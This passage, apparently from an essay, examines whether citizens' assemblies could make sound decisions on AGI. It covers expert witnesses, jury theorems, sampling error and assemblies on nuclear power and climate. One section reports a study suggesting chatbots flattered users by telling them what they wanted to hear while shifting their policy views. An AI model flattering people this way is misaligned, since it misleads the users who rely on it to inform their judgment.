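The fall among experts came from just two people, so it may mean nothing, but the pattern among the rest is clearer. In only an hour, newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers about the fate of humanity, 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

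The result doesn't predict what an assembly would decide. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. They heard one main speaker, and the person raising objections was there partly to draw out his case. Nobody surveyed a control group or asked the audience again a month later. To answer the question, they also had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, whereas an assembly with binding power would exist to impede them if necessary.

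The study does give organisers a reason to be careful, because most members of an assembly would be newcomers, like the people at Harvard whose estimates changed most. If Soares can raise their estimates in an hour, a persuasive optimist might well lower them, though Kestin and Soares didn't test this.

### Finding the witnesses

Choosing a balanced set of speakers is harder than it sounds. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, studied the witnesses at three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in Scotland in 2013 and 2014. Each jury had 15 to 18 members and met on two Saturdays. The plan was for all three juries to hear the same five witnesses: one neutral, two in favour of wind farms and two against. Each witness would speak for 10 to 15 minutes and then take questions for about 20.

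Few witnesses could attend all three, so the organisers needed substitutes. They approached 25 people and got seven, including a member of the project's supervisory board who stepped in because the organisers could find nobody else. Two-thirds of those they approached said they were too busy. All seven witnesses were men, although the organisers had invited several women. The witnesses were unpaid, which probably favours people who feel strongly or whose employers want them there. A Canadian project on electricity approached 34 people to get seven.

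The organisers had told witnesses to help jurors with their task, and had asked the partisan ones to offer evidence and arguments from their own side. At least three witnesses thought their job was to educate the jurors, and four doubted how much the jurors could learn. One complained of "taking ordinary people, literally off the street" and expecting them to absorb advanced material in a day. A witness who sees the jurors as pupils may be less willing to explain why other experts disagree with him. (Observers of France's citizens' convention on climate also worried about how much its experts influenced the members.)

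Drury, Elstub and colleagues analysed how jurors argued at the same three events. Jurors applied local knowledge more to evidence about economics than to evidence about health or the environment. This makes sense, since someone who lives near a wind farm may know who got the jobs but can't see its effect on carbon emissions. On AGI, assembly members could similarly test claims about work, schools or customer service against their own experience, but they would have much less relevant experience when a witness described how a superintelligence might behave.

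An assembly with real power over AI might attract more volunteer witnesses than the wind farm juries did, but many would presumably come from companies and campaigns. Neutral witnesses would be harder to find. Some of the best-informed people would also have signed confidentiality agreements with the companies they had worked for.

### Would members simply defer?

Members who can't judge between experts may adopt whatever view most experts seem to hold. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), a post on an online forum, proposed legal rights for some AI systems. In the discussion there in June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who researches ways of keeping AI systems under control, asked what 100 randomly chosen English speakers would decide, after several months of reading and talking to experts, about accelerating AI at some risk of violent disempowerment.

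Barnett expected participants largely to defer to expert opinion. He guessed that they would let AI development continue at about its current rate, perhaps slightly slower, with more regulation on familiar matters such as job losses and harm to children. He also expected a significant minority to insist on staying ahead of China. He said he probably wouldn't change his mind even if the group called for a pause. He argued that several months isn't long enough to master such a complex question, and that people rightly trust those with PhDs to design vaccine policy over those who have read about vaccines online for a few months.

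In an earlier forum post, *Deliberative Polling*, qfrerichs (2019) proposed a Deliberative Poll on AGI, partly because past polls had changed people's opinions a great deal. Both writers could be right, because people with no settled view of AGI could change their minds a lot by moving towards the experts.

Barnett may be right about deference, but it would lead to a different answer than when he wrote, now that Amodei, Altman and Musk have all backed slower development. A group that deferred to prominent people in AI might have backed the existing pace in 2025 and a slowdown in late 2026. Its answer would also depend on whom the organisers presented as mainstream.

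If members deferred to experts on everything, an assembly would add little, since a government could survey the experts for less money. But members can defer on some questions and not others. They might accept the researchers' median estimate of 5% and find that risk intolerable, even if many of those researchers are content to carry on. Members don't always do as experts suggest. In the German food assembly, groups dismissed some of the academics' comments on their drafts.

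### Don't juries already do this?

Supporters of assemblies can point out that lay people already make binding decisions on expert evidence. In a murder trial, jurors with no scientific training may have to decide which of two pathologists to believe, and their verdict can send someone to prison for life. It may seem odd for society to trust twelve random people with that decision but not trust 160 people, who have more time, with decisions about AI.

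Criminal juries have a lot of help, though. A judge decides what evidence they may hear. Under a 1923 ruling, many American courts admitted scientific testimony only if its methods were generally accepted in their field. In 1993 the Supreme Court gave federal judges a broader test, which also considers whether other scientists have reviewed the work. Goldman notes that courts screen evidence this way because they assume jurors are likely to be influenced by any expert they hear. The jurors' question is also narrow, usually whether the defendant did a particular thing, and the law sets how sure they must be. A convicted defendant can appeal.

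Even with this help, a trial can go badly wrong. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician, had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of one such death. That is correct only if the two deaths are independent, which they may not be, because brothers share genes and a home. Jurors also needed to compare the figure with the chance of a double murder, which is very rare too. The judge warned them not to convict on statistics alone, but let them hear the number. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, after Clark had spent more than three years in prison. It did so mainly because a pathologist hadn't disclosed some test results, but it also criticised the statistic.

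An assembly on AGI would be more prone to similar mistakes if it asked a broad question such as "how fast should AI develop?" and let witnesses say anything. Like a court, it could ask a narrower question, such as whether a company has shown that its safeguards meet a set standard. The courts' screening of expert evidence would be harder to copy. A rule that admitted only generally accepted methods might exclude most forecasts about superintelligence, both frightening and reassuring, because the field has no accepted way of making them. A looser rule would give a lot of power to whoever applied it.

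Appeals would help only with mistakes that people could still undo.

### What would help?

The obvious first step is to call opposing witnesses, so that members hear each expert's claims challenged by someone motivated to find the flaws. This risks false balance, because two speakers on each side can make the field look evenly split when the real split might be nine to one. Organisers could give members the full range of expert survey answers before the witnesses speak. They also shouldn't assume that there are only two sides. One expert may think AGI is decades away, another that it is close and safe, and a third that it is close and deadly, while a fourth may worry mainly about who will own it.

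The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk goes further in *Politics and Expertise* (2021), where she revives the science court, an idea the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967. Kantrowitz wanted scientists on each side of a dispute to argue before a panel of other scientists, who would rule on the facts and leave values to politicians. Pamuk thinks facts and values are too entangled to be divided this way. In her version, experts would argue and cross-examine one another before a jury of randomly chosen citizens, who would also decide the policy question.

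A courtroom format would suit AGI in some ways. An opposing expert knows which assumptions to attack, and could ask whether a forecast depends on AI research speeding itself up, a question members might never think of. But a courtroom rewards the polished debaters that Levy worries about, and encourages experts to defend a position when they might otherwise admit doubt. It might work better if each witness first had to write down what both sides accept and what discovery would change their mind.

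Members could also choose witnesses themselves. In South Australia in 2016, a jury of 50 people considering the state's role in the nuclear industry picked speakers from a list of 85, according to Roberts and colleagues. A larger jury of 350 later chose from 200 names, including 40 that jurors had added. Letting members choose makes it harder for organisers to fix the result, but newcomers to a subject don't know who they need to hear, and may pick speakers they already agree with. A sensible compromise is for organisers to choose the first speakers and members the later ones, with some places for experts requested by a minority of members.

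An experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore suggests that requiring witnesses to declare their interests can backfire. People estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosure is still worth having, but assembly members would need to be told how to use it and to hear from somebody without the same interest.

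A newer possibility is to give every member an AI assistant that can explain terms and check claims, but the assistant would also influence members' views. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six AI models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The 65 proposals, 34 of them about chatbots, came from four earlier Deliberative Polls, so the researchers could compare how talking to an AI and taking part in a poll changed people's minds.

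After chatbot conversations averaging ten minutes, about 44% of those who had discussed policy said their views had changed. Their views tended to shift in the same direction as in the Deliberative Polls, while the control group's didn't. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence was broadly healthy, though they accept that chatbots may persuade people by quite different means. Unlike the polls, the chatbots didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The researchers suspect the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow participants are less likely to do.

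The six models also had very similar effects. This eases the worry that a single company's model will push its users in an unusual direction, but it also means that consulting several models may add little independent evidence. On AGI, the companies that make the models also have a large stake in the answer.

Other AI tools help groups write joint statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, discuss one called the "Habermas Machine" in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* It drafts statements from people's written opinions, predicts how each person would rank the drafts and picks a winner by simulating an election. Participants endorsed its statements more than statements written by human mediators. This could save an assembly a lot of time, but a statement that everyone likes may still rely on the forecast of an expert who is wrong.

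An AI assistant seems safest for tasks whose results members can check, such as finding what a witness said earlier or listing the best objections to a claim, with links to sources. Opposing witnesses could review its explanations before members rely on them. Organisers could also test it for flattery by asking the same question twice, once as someone who fears AGI and once as someone who is eager for it, and comparing the answers.

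## Would the group's judgment be sound, and would a second assembly agree?

Some members of an assembly will trust the wrong expert, but the vote can still be right if enough of the others don't. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when to expect this, in a result philosophers call the jury theorem.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem covers a vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every member has the same chance p of picking the correct one. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. For an odd number of members n, the chance that the majority is right is then:

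P = the sum, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. As the group grows, P rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

If 101 members are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, so a critic who thinks lay people would do worse than chance on AGI can use the theorem too. A larger group can also make up for some lack of expertise. A majority of eleven specialists who are each right 65% of the time would be right about 85% of the time, roughly the same as 101 lay people who are each right 55% of the time.

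Nobody knows p for a question about AGI, and the votes wouldn't be independent. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, members can still make the same mistake because their votes have common causes. Members of an assembly read the same briefing and hear the same witnesses. Suppose there is a 30% chance that this shared evidence is misleading and lowers each member's chance of being right from 55% to 45%. The majority of 101 members would then be right about 64% of the time (0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 16%).

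| Members | Majority right, independent votes | Majority right, 30% chance of misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 11 | 63% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 64% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 70% |

Adding members cannot raise the last column above 70%, because the whole group leans the wrong way the other 30% of the time. If the chance of misleading evidence were halved to 15%, the majority of 101 members would be right about 74% of the time, which is better than 1,001 members manage with the worse briefing. An organiser with spare money should probably spend it on checking the evidence before inviting more people.

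### Can a diverse group beat a group of experts?

Condorcet's theorem treats members as interchangeable, but the political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks their differences make a lay group intelligent. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2013), she argues that a group solving a problem often gains more from cognitive diversity (different ways of seeing a problem and looking for solutions) than from each member's ability, because very able people tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places.

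Landemore imagines three French legislators choosing a city for a pilot programme. The first suggests Marseille, because he thinks the programme needs a big city. The second says Paris would be a better big city. The third points out that Paris is expensive and a medium-sized city like Grenoble would do. That reminds the first of Caen, an even better choice that none of them had proposed at the start. Landemore concludes that a lottery is the best way to choose representatives, since nobody can predict which problems will come up or which ways of thinking they will need.

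Her main support is a computer model by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page, published in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) explains it clearly. The model has 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the task is to find a point with a high value. Each "problem solver" is a simple program with three step lengths, such as 3, 8 and 2. It looks 3 points ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 8, then 2, and so on until none of its steps leads to a higher value. Programs in a team take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Hong and Page found that teams of randomly chosen programs usually found higher values than teams of the programs that had scored best alone.

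Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which Page later summed up as "diversity trumps ability". The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argues that the theorem, once corrected, adds almost nothing to its assumptions, which are that no single solver always finds the best answer, that all the solvers together always do, and that many copies of one solver do no better than one copy.

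Thompson illustrates the proof with a die. Suppose there are six kinds of solver, with unlimited copies of each, and kind 1 is the best. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce all six kinds, and a group with all six always finds the answer. If we instead roll 10,000 times and keep the fifty best solvers as the "experts," they will all be copies of kind 1, which sometimes fails. The mixed group does better only because it includes every kind of solver.

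People don't behave like the identical copies in the Hong-Page theorem, which do no better together than one does alone. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, imagines 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which was then unsolved. Under the theorem's assumptions, they could do no more than one Tao. Landemore has said that a random group of people who think differently would do better than "a bunch of Einsteins", but the model assumes from the start that a bunch of Einsteins is no better than one.

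This criticism of the theorem seems right, but the argument about the simulation is more even. Thompson says the random teams did well because they were random, not because they were diverse. The teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random team. Daniel Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though he finds her point about randomness valuable. Daniel Singer defends the original reading in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, and says the dispute shows that people need to be clearer about how they measure diversity.

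Singer's diagnosis is plausible. Hong and Page's measure counts the programs (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they use the same three step lengths. Holman and colleagues, who include Singer, instead built diverse teams by repeating as few step lengths as possible. Those teams beat the random teams in the original set-up.

But Holman and colleagues also found that the best programs weren't experts in any ordinary sense. The researchers split the ring in half and compared each program's results on the two halves. Success on one half explained only about 1% of the variation on the other, so the top scorers were mostly lucky. The researchers then made neighbouring points similar in value, so that a program that did well in one place tended to do well elsewhere. With the other settings unchanged, teams of top performers beat random teams on all but the roughest rings.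 Random teams did better against them when the researchers gave the programs more step lengths to choose from, or let every program propose a move before the team chose the best. Mixed teams often did well.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. The most defensible lesson for AGI is that a random group shouldn't expect to beat specialists where real expertise exists, as it does on whether a particular safeguard works. It makes less sense to assume that the best-known specialists have an advantage on questions where nobody has a track record, such as how to govern a superintelligence.

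### What if nobody can check the answer?

Landemore's argument depends on members recognising a better proposal when they hear one. In her example, everyone can see that Paris beats Marseille and that Caen beats Grenoble. She acknowledges that this assumes an "oracle" that gives the value of any proposed solution accurately and with little effort.

An assembly on superintelligence would have no oracle to check its answers against. If it prohibited the technology, nobody would find out what the technology would have done. If it allowed the technology and twenty years passed safely, members might have judged well or been lucky. They could also move from a good proposal to a worse one that sounded better, which the programs in the model can never do. The experimental study *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems whose right answer is hard to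 demonstrate.

The economist John Weymark's *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that the model also fails when there are only two options. In the model, nobody ever moves from the better option to the worse one, so anyone who can move from the worse to the better always reaches the right answer. But the theorem assumes that no individual always reaches the right answer, so everyone who starts at the worse option stays there, and so does the group. The theorem therefore cannot apply to a yes-or-no question such as "Should anyone build superintelligence?"

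*The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* defends diversity without relying on an oracle. It starts from the idea that each extra person who thinks the same way adds less than the last, and argues that a lottery makes better use of this than elections or rule by experts. But it also argues that diversity alone can't show that democratic deliberation is better than every alternative.

Landemore's case is most convincing when members are working out the details of a policy. Suppose an assembly were drafting a rule requiring AI companies to report accidents. A nurse might know how hospital staff avoid filling in accident reports, and an accountant might see how a company could move its riskiest work to a subsidiary. The other members could recognise at once that these problems were real.

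### Would a second assembly agree?

Condorcet and Landemore assume that some answers are better than others. On a question of values, an assembly might instead try to find out what the public would want if everyone had the assembly's time and information. A random sample can get this wrong by chance, which is called sampling error.

Suppose the public, once informed, would split 52 to 48 in favour of a pause. A random panel of 101 people would show a majority against the pause about 34% of the time. If the split were 60 to 40, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

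| How the informed public would split | A panel of 101 shows the opposite majority | Three such panels show the same majority | At least 60% of one panel back the more popular side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 34% | 32% | 6% |
| 55–45 | 16% | 60% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 2% | 94% | 51% |
| 70–30 | Under 0.1% | Over 99% | 99% |

These figures assume a purely random draw and independent votes. Quotas for traits such as age and education can reduce the error a little if those traits predict how people vote. Discussion probably increases it, since one persuasive member may sway a dozen others in one panel, and the next panel may have no such member.

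One remedy is a supermajority rule. If a pause needs 60% of the panel's votes, it has less than a 1% chance of passing when the public would reject it 52 to 48. But the rule also blocks a pause about half the time when 60% of the informed public want one. And it favours whatever happens when the vote fails. If prohibiting superintelligence takes 60%, companies keep building it after a 55% vote to stop, whereas if permitting it takes 60%, they have to stop after a 55% vote to continue. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which mistake is worse, and should do so before anyone knows how the vote will go.

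Another remedy is to run parallel panels, separately drawn groups that consider the same question without contact. If three panels agree, the public's view probably isn't close. Three panels reduce sampling error slightly less than one big panel does. If the public is split 52–48, at least two of three 101-person panels will side with the minority about 27% of the time, compared with 24% for a single panel of 303. Separate panels are still worth having because comparing them also shows how much the result depends on the facilitators, the witnesses and the people who talked most. But if every panel uses the same briefing, they can all make the same mistake.

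Few assemblies have been truly repeated. The closest large-scale case is in Canada, where two provinces gave separate assemblies much the same question about electoral reform. In 2004, British Columbia's members preferred the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates, to a mixed system of local and party-list seats by 123 to 31. In 2007, Ontario's members preferred the mixed system by 75 to 25. Both assemblies wanted to replace the existing system, but sampling error can't explain such large majorities for opposite replacements. The provinces differ in geography and politics, and each assembly had its own staff and teaching. A large majority in one assembly therefore doesn't guarantee that another would agree.

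A smaller Australian case comes closer to a controlled comparison. Chris Degeling and colleagues (2020) held four juries, with 50 people in total, in different parts of New South Wales to consider using patients' data and machine learning to detect disease outbreaks. Almost all the jurors supported using the data for public health research if it didn't identify patients. Three juries voted narrowly in favour of health authorities using it to run a live surveillance system, and one voted narrowly against. With about a dozen people in each jury, chance could easily produce that split. A government that had held only one of these juries would have had a clear answer on research but an unreliable one on surveillance.

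An assembly on AGI could use this pattern. Organisers might accept a result above 60% and refer any narrower result to a new panel with different witnesses. The second panel would add expense and delay, and the delay matters if companies are about to train a dangerous model.

### Who says yes to the invitation?

Enlarging an assembly reduces sampling error but not the error from self-selection, so a larger assembly can be more likely to misrepresent the public. Suppose the public favours a pause by 52 to 48, but opponents are 25% more likely than supporters to accept an invitation, perhaps because they find AI exciting. Opponents then make up about 54% of the volunteers. A panel of 101 drawn at random from those volunteers would have a majority against the pause about 76% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 would have one about 99% of the time.

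Organisers use quotas to correct for this, as the German food assembly did when too many graduates volunteered. But a quota is only sure to correct the traits it covers. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* by drawing simulated panels from 1,151 people in Britain whose views on climate change they knew. Panels that matched the group on traits such as age, sex, education and region were no better than simple random draws at reflecting its level of concern about climate change. Adding party allegiance hardly helped. Panels came much closer with a quota for climate concern itself.

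This strengthens the case for a quota for attitudes to AI. Kalayci and colleagues also asked people which of two imaginary members would represent them better on climate change. Respondents gave more weight to party and climate concern than to any demographic trait.

To set an attitude quota, organisers need a good survey of what the public thinks, and results in the polls on slowing AI varied widely depending on the question. Applicants could also lie about their views to get a seat. Even honest volunteers may differ from other people who hold the same opinion, for instance by being more confident or having more free time. Compulsory service, as in many court juries, would remove much of the bias, but several months of meetings would be a lot to require of people.

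Dropouts can make a panel less representative, so Assos and colleagues designed a way to choose substitutes using each member's estimated chance of leaving. On data from real assemblies, their method kept panels more representative than the usual methods did and needed fewer substitutes.

### Do confident speakers take over?

Even a balanced group can reach a skewed result if a few people do most of the talking. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) had 94 groups of five discuss how to share out earnings. When women were in the minority and the group decided by majority vote, they spoke much less than their share. When the group had to agree unanimously, the gap disappeared, probably because the others needed every member's consent. A unanimity rule wouldn't suit a whole assembly, since a single member could block everything, but small groups could use one when they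 draft proposals.

People who talk more in a group don't always win the others over. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn tested whether small groups in 21 Deliberative Polls moved towards the views their privileged members held at the start, as they should have if those members dominated. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, the researchers found no strong or regular movement of this kind. Fishkin invented Deliberative Polling, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but the sample is large. These groups also had trained moderators, balanced briefings and no need to reach a joint decision. An assembly has to agree on a text, which gives a forceful member more to gain.

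To study what sways people, Goyal and colleagues used an AI model to classify 6,232 statements from 116 online groups with members from 38 American colleges. Groups tended to move towards a proposal when speakers voiced more support for it, and even members who had said nothing on the subject moved somewhat. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, but saying something new made no comparable difference.

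This is mildly encouraging, because reasons seem to have mattered more than novelty. But the study had no control group, so it can't show that the statements caused the changes. It also counted examples and anecdotes as justification, so a vivid story about a rogue chatbot might score well.

The standard defence is to put a facilitator in each small group, as the German food assembly did. The online platform that Goyal and colleagues studied manages speaking turns automatically, with a queue and a 45-second limit per turn. Members can also vote in secret at the end, and write down their views before the discussion so that the first speaker doesn't set everyone else's starting point.

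### Does discussion make people more extreme?

When people who already lean the same way talk together, they often end up leaning further. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this group polarization. In 2005 he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Participants met in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike.

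They had no briefing, no opposing witnesses and little time, so the experiment shows more about what an assembly should avoid than about what one is like. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) gave like-minded groups information, facilitators and discussion rules. Participants who began hostile to immigration became more tolerant, even in groups where everyone had started on the same side.

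The wider evidence on whether discussion polarizes people is divided. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty studies, of which about half found that discussion increased polarization and half that it reduced it. In their own two large online polls, disagreement grew on some questions and shrank on others. They also ranked participants from most sceptical to most supportive and checked whether the order changed after discussion. It changed more than in the control group on 97% of the questions in a poll about the metaverse and 93% in one about generative AI. If discussion had only pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, the order would have stayed the same.

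An assembly on AGI would still be at some risk because it resembled the public. Suppose three-quarters of members arrive wanting slower development, close to the share the Quinnipiac poll found among Americans. If organisers seat them at random in groups of eight, about 10% of the groups will have no dissenters, and about 37% will have at most one. A single dissenter may keep quiet. Organisers could seat dissenters in pairs, reshuffle the groups after each session, and have every group hear the best opposing case from someone who believes it. They should also record members' opinions before and after each stage, so that outsiders can see whether a shift followed new evidence or only discussion among people who already agreed.

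## How have assemblies done on other technical subjects?

Experiments can isolate one source of error at a time, but a real assembly has to read the briefing, decide whom to believe and produce an answer, often while politicians and lobbyists watch. Lay people have done this on several technical subjects, and four well-known cases concern nuclear reactors, nuclear waste, climate change and gene technology.

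### Finishing two South Korean reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to stop construction of two nuclear reactors near Busan, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. By then the builders had finished almost 30% of the work and spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Japanese research institute IDE-JETRO (2018) describes public opinion as split. Moon's government set up a committee to ask a panel of citizens whether to finish or cancel the reactors, and Aju Daily reports that he promised to respect its recommendation. The company building the reactors suspended work for three months in the meantime. It expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

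The committee chose 500 people, balanced by age, sex and existing opinion about the reactors. Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, reports that 478 of them came to an orientation day in September and 471 eventually voted. Members received a 70-page sourcebook by post. The committee wrote the chapters on the process and on nuclear power, and each side wrote a chapter arguing its case. In mid-October the members spent a three-day weekend hearing experts from both sides and talking in small groups. The method was close to a Deliberative Poll, since the result came from surveys and members didn't have to agree on a text.

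In the committee's first survey, 36.6% of the panel wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to cancel them and the rest were undecided. By the end, 59.5% wanted to finish them and 40.5% didn't, as Jung (2017) reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*. If the informed public had been evenly divided, fewer than one in 10,000 random panels of 471 would show a majority this large for finishing them. On a broader question about the country's energy, 53.2% of members wanted to rely less on nuclear power.

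Moon accepted the result, although it meant breaking his election promise. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he asked the promise's supporters to accept it too. Construction resumed, and since 2018 a group of ordinary citizens has observed the work and suggested improvements, according to Kim, a reporter for the newspaper Asia Economy.

The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticises the short time for deliberation and the neglect of people living near the plant, who had become more worried about its safety after an earthquake less than 50 kilometres away. A panel that mirrors the whole country will contain very few people from any one village, even if that village faces most of the danger. Some critics in the nuclear field also thought that the last presentation, by the campaign to cancel the reactors, influenced the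 members' final answers too much.

### Importing nuclear waste to South Australia

In 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that South Australia consider storing other countries' nuclear waste for money. In a business case for the project, the engineering firm Jacobs had projected A$257 billion in revenue and A$145 billion in costs. The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, started a public consultation. A first citizens' jury of 50 people chose which parts of the commission's report the public should discuss. A second jury of about 350 then considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could take the waste.

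The second jury met for six days over three weekends in October and November, as World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports. Members heard from specialists in safety, economics and the environment, from the nuclear industry and from Aboriginal communities, and chose many of the speakers themselves. Two-thirds of them concluded that the state should not take the waste "under any circumstances". Their 50-page report cited economics, safety, a lack of trust and the absence of consent, particularly from Aboriginal elders, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). They thought the economic forecasts rested on unsubstantiated assumptions.

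Weatherill had made no promise like Moon's, and he first said the debate wasn't over. He then suggested a referendum. But the opposition had turned against the plan, and a Green member of the upper house said the government lacked the votes there to hold one, according to *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?*, an article in the activist archive Linksunten Indymedia. By mid-2017 Weatherill was calling the plan "dead". The jury probably helped to kill the plan, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the opposition's change of mind.

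Supporters of nuclear power objected to how the organisers had chosen the jury. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* puts "randomly" in quotation marks and argues that the selection favoured people who opted in. This is a familiar problem with volunteers, since people who opposed nuclear waste had more reason to give up three weekends than people who were indifferent.

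### The French climate convention

In November 2018, a planned increase in France's carbon tax helped set off months of protests by the "yellow vests". President Emmanuel Macron responded by announcing the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, an assembly on climate policy. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed account of it in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*. They belonged to a group of 30 researchers, including Landemore, who watched the proceedings.

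The prime minister asked for measures that would cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Organisers contacted 11,400 people from a list of randomly generated telephone numbers and used quotas to choose the members from those willing to take part. They didn't balance the group by views on climate change, and the members were somewhat more worried about the environment than the public. About 150 people met for seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, with two shorter sessions online during the pandemic. The process cost €6.7 million.

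Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the government, and asked in return for text that was ready to enact. Few lay people can write a law, so the members had 19 technical advisers and six lawyers. The members worked in five groups, on housing, work, transport, food and consumption. After each session, facilitators compiled a group's ideas, the technical advisers assessed them and the lawyers put them into legal language. At the next session, the group corrected the new version and sent it through the same steps again. Members could also reject a legal text that misrepresented what they wanted if at least 15 of them voted against it, and they rejected 5 of the 95 texts.

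Giraudet and colleagues saw several ways in which organisers and experts influenced the result:

- The committee running the convention built the five groups around how people use energy. This left the question of how France should generate it, including the role of nuclear power, largely off the agenda.
- The committee chose most of the speakers and didn't always distinguish academics from campaigners.
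- Experts on the same subject took turns to speak but had no chance to challenge one another's evidence.
- Some advisers pushed for measures they liked or tried to get rid of others, and the facilitators didn't always stop them.

But the members didn't always follow the experts. Their proposals on buildings and farm subsidies strongly reflected expert opinion, while those on speed limits and the food industry departed from what most experts had suggested. Members told the researchers that the advisers mainly helped refine their ideas and played a limited part in proposing new ones. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the citizens remained responsible for the result. That seems fair for the general direction of the proposals, but it's harder to believe of every detail in a 460-page report full of legal appendices.

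The members' independence also had a drawback. In the first session, 72 of the 136 who answered a survey supported raising the carbon tax to limit emissions. In the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion among economists, saying they weren't there to make up for the government's failings. One said a question in the researchers' survey proved there was a hidden plan to make the convention endorse the tax. The researchers admitted that some of their questions could seem biased, and rewrote them. The convention never returned to the subject, and by June 57% of those voting favoured a five-year moratorium on discussing an increase. Many economists regard a carbon tax as one of the cheapest ways to cut emissions. The members reached their position after an outburst had ended the discussion, though they may have judged correctly that France wouldn't accept the tax.

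At the final session, members voted on 44 blocks of measures, under rules they had learned a few hours earlier. They passed 43 blocks, containing 149 measures, and rejected one that would have cut the working week from 35 hours to 28. A lower speed limit on motorways passed with 60% of the vote, and every other block that passed got at least 85%. These large majorities are less impressive than they look, because each member had helped to write only about a fifth of the measures, and someone who disliked one measure could reject it only by rejecting its whole block.

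### How many of the 149 proposals did France adopt?

A week after the vote, Macron said he would support 146 of the 149 proposals. He turned down the lower speed limit, a 4% tax on dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. The government then rewrote many of the others into a bill, which parliament passed in July 2021 after considering more than 7,000 amendments.

Later estimates of how many proposals France adopted vary widely. European Alternatives, a campaign group, says that in 2021 only 15 proposals were "effectively implemented". Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, count 20% as implemented and another 51% as implemented in modified form. Antoine Vergne, in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, says more than 60% "are now implemented in policy" and uses this to argue that assemblies could oversee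 AGI.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 146 of 149 (98%) | Proposals that Macron said he would support, before the government had drafted the law |
| 15 of 149 (10%) | Proposals that European Alternatives considered effectively implemented as the climate law went through in 2021 |
| 20% | Proposals that Averchenkova and colleagues judged implemented by 2025 |
| 71% | The same 20%, plus the 51% implemented in a modified form |
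| More than 60% | Not defined by Vergne, but plausible only if it includes modified proposals |

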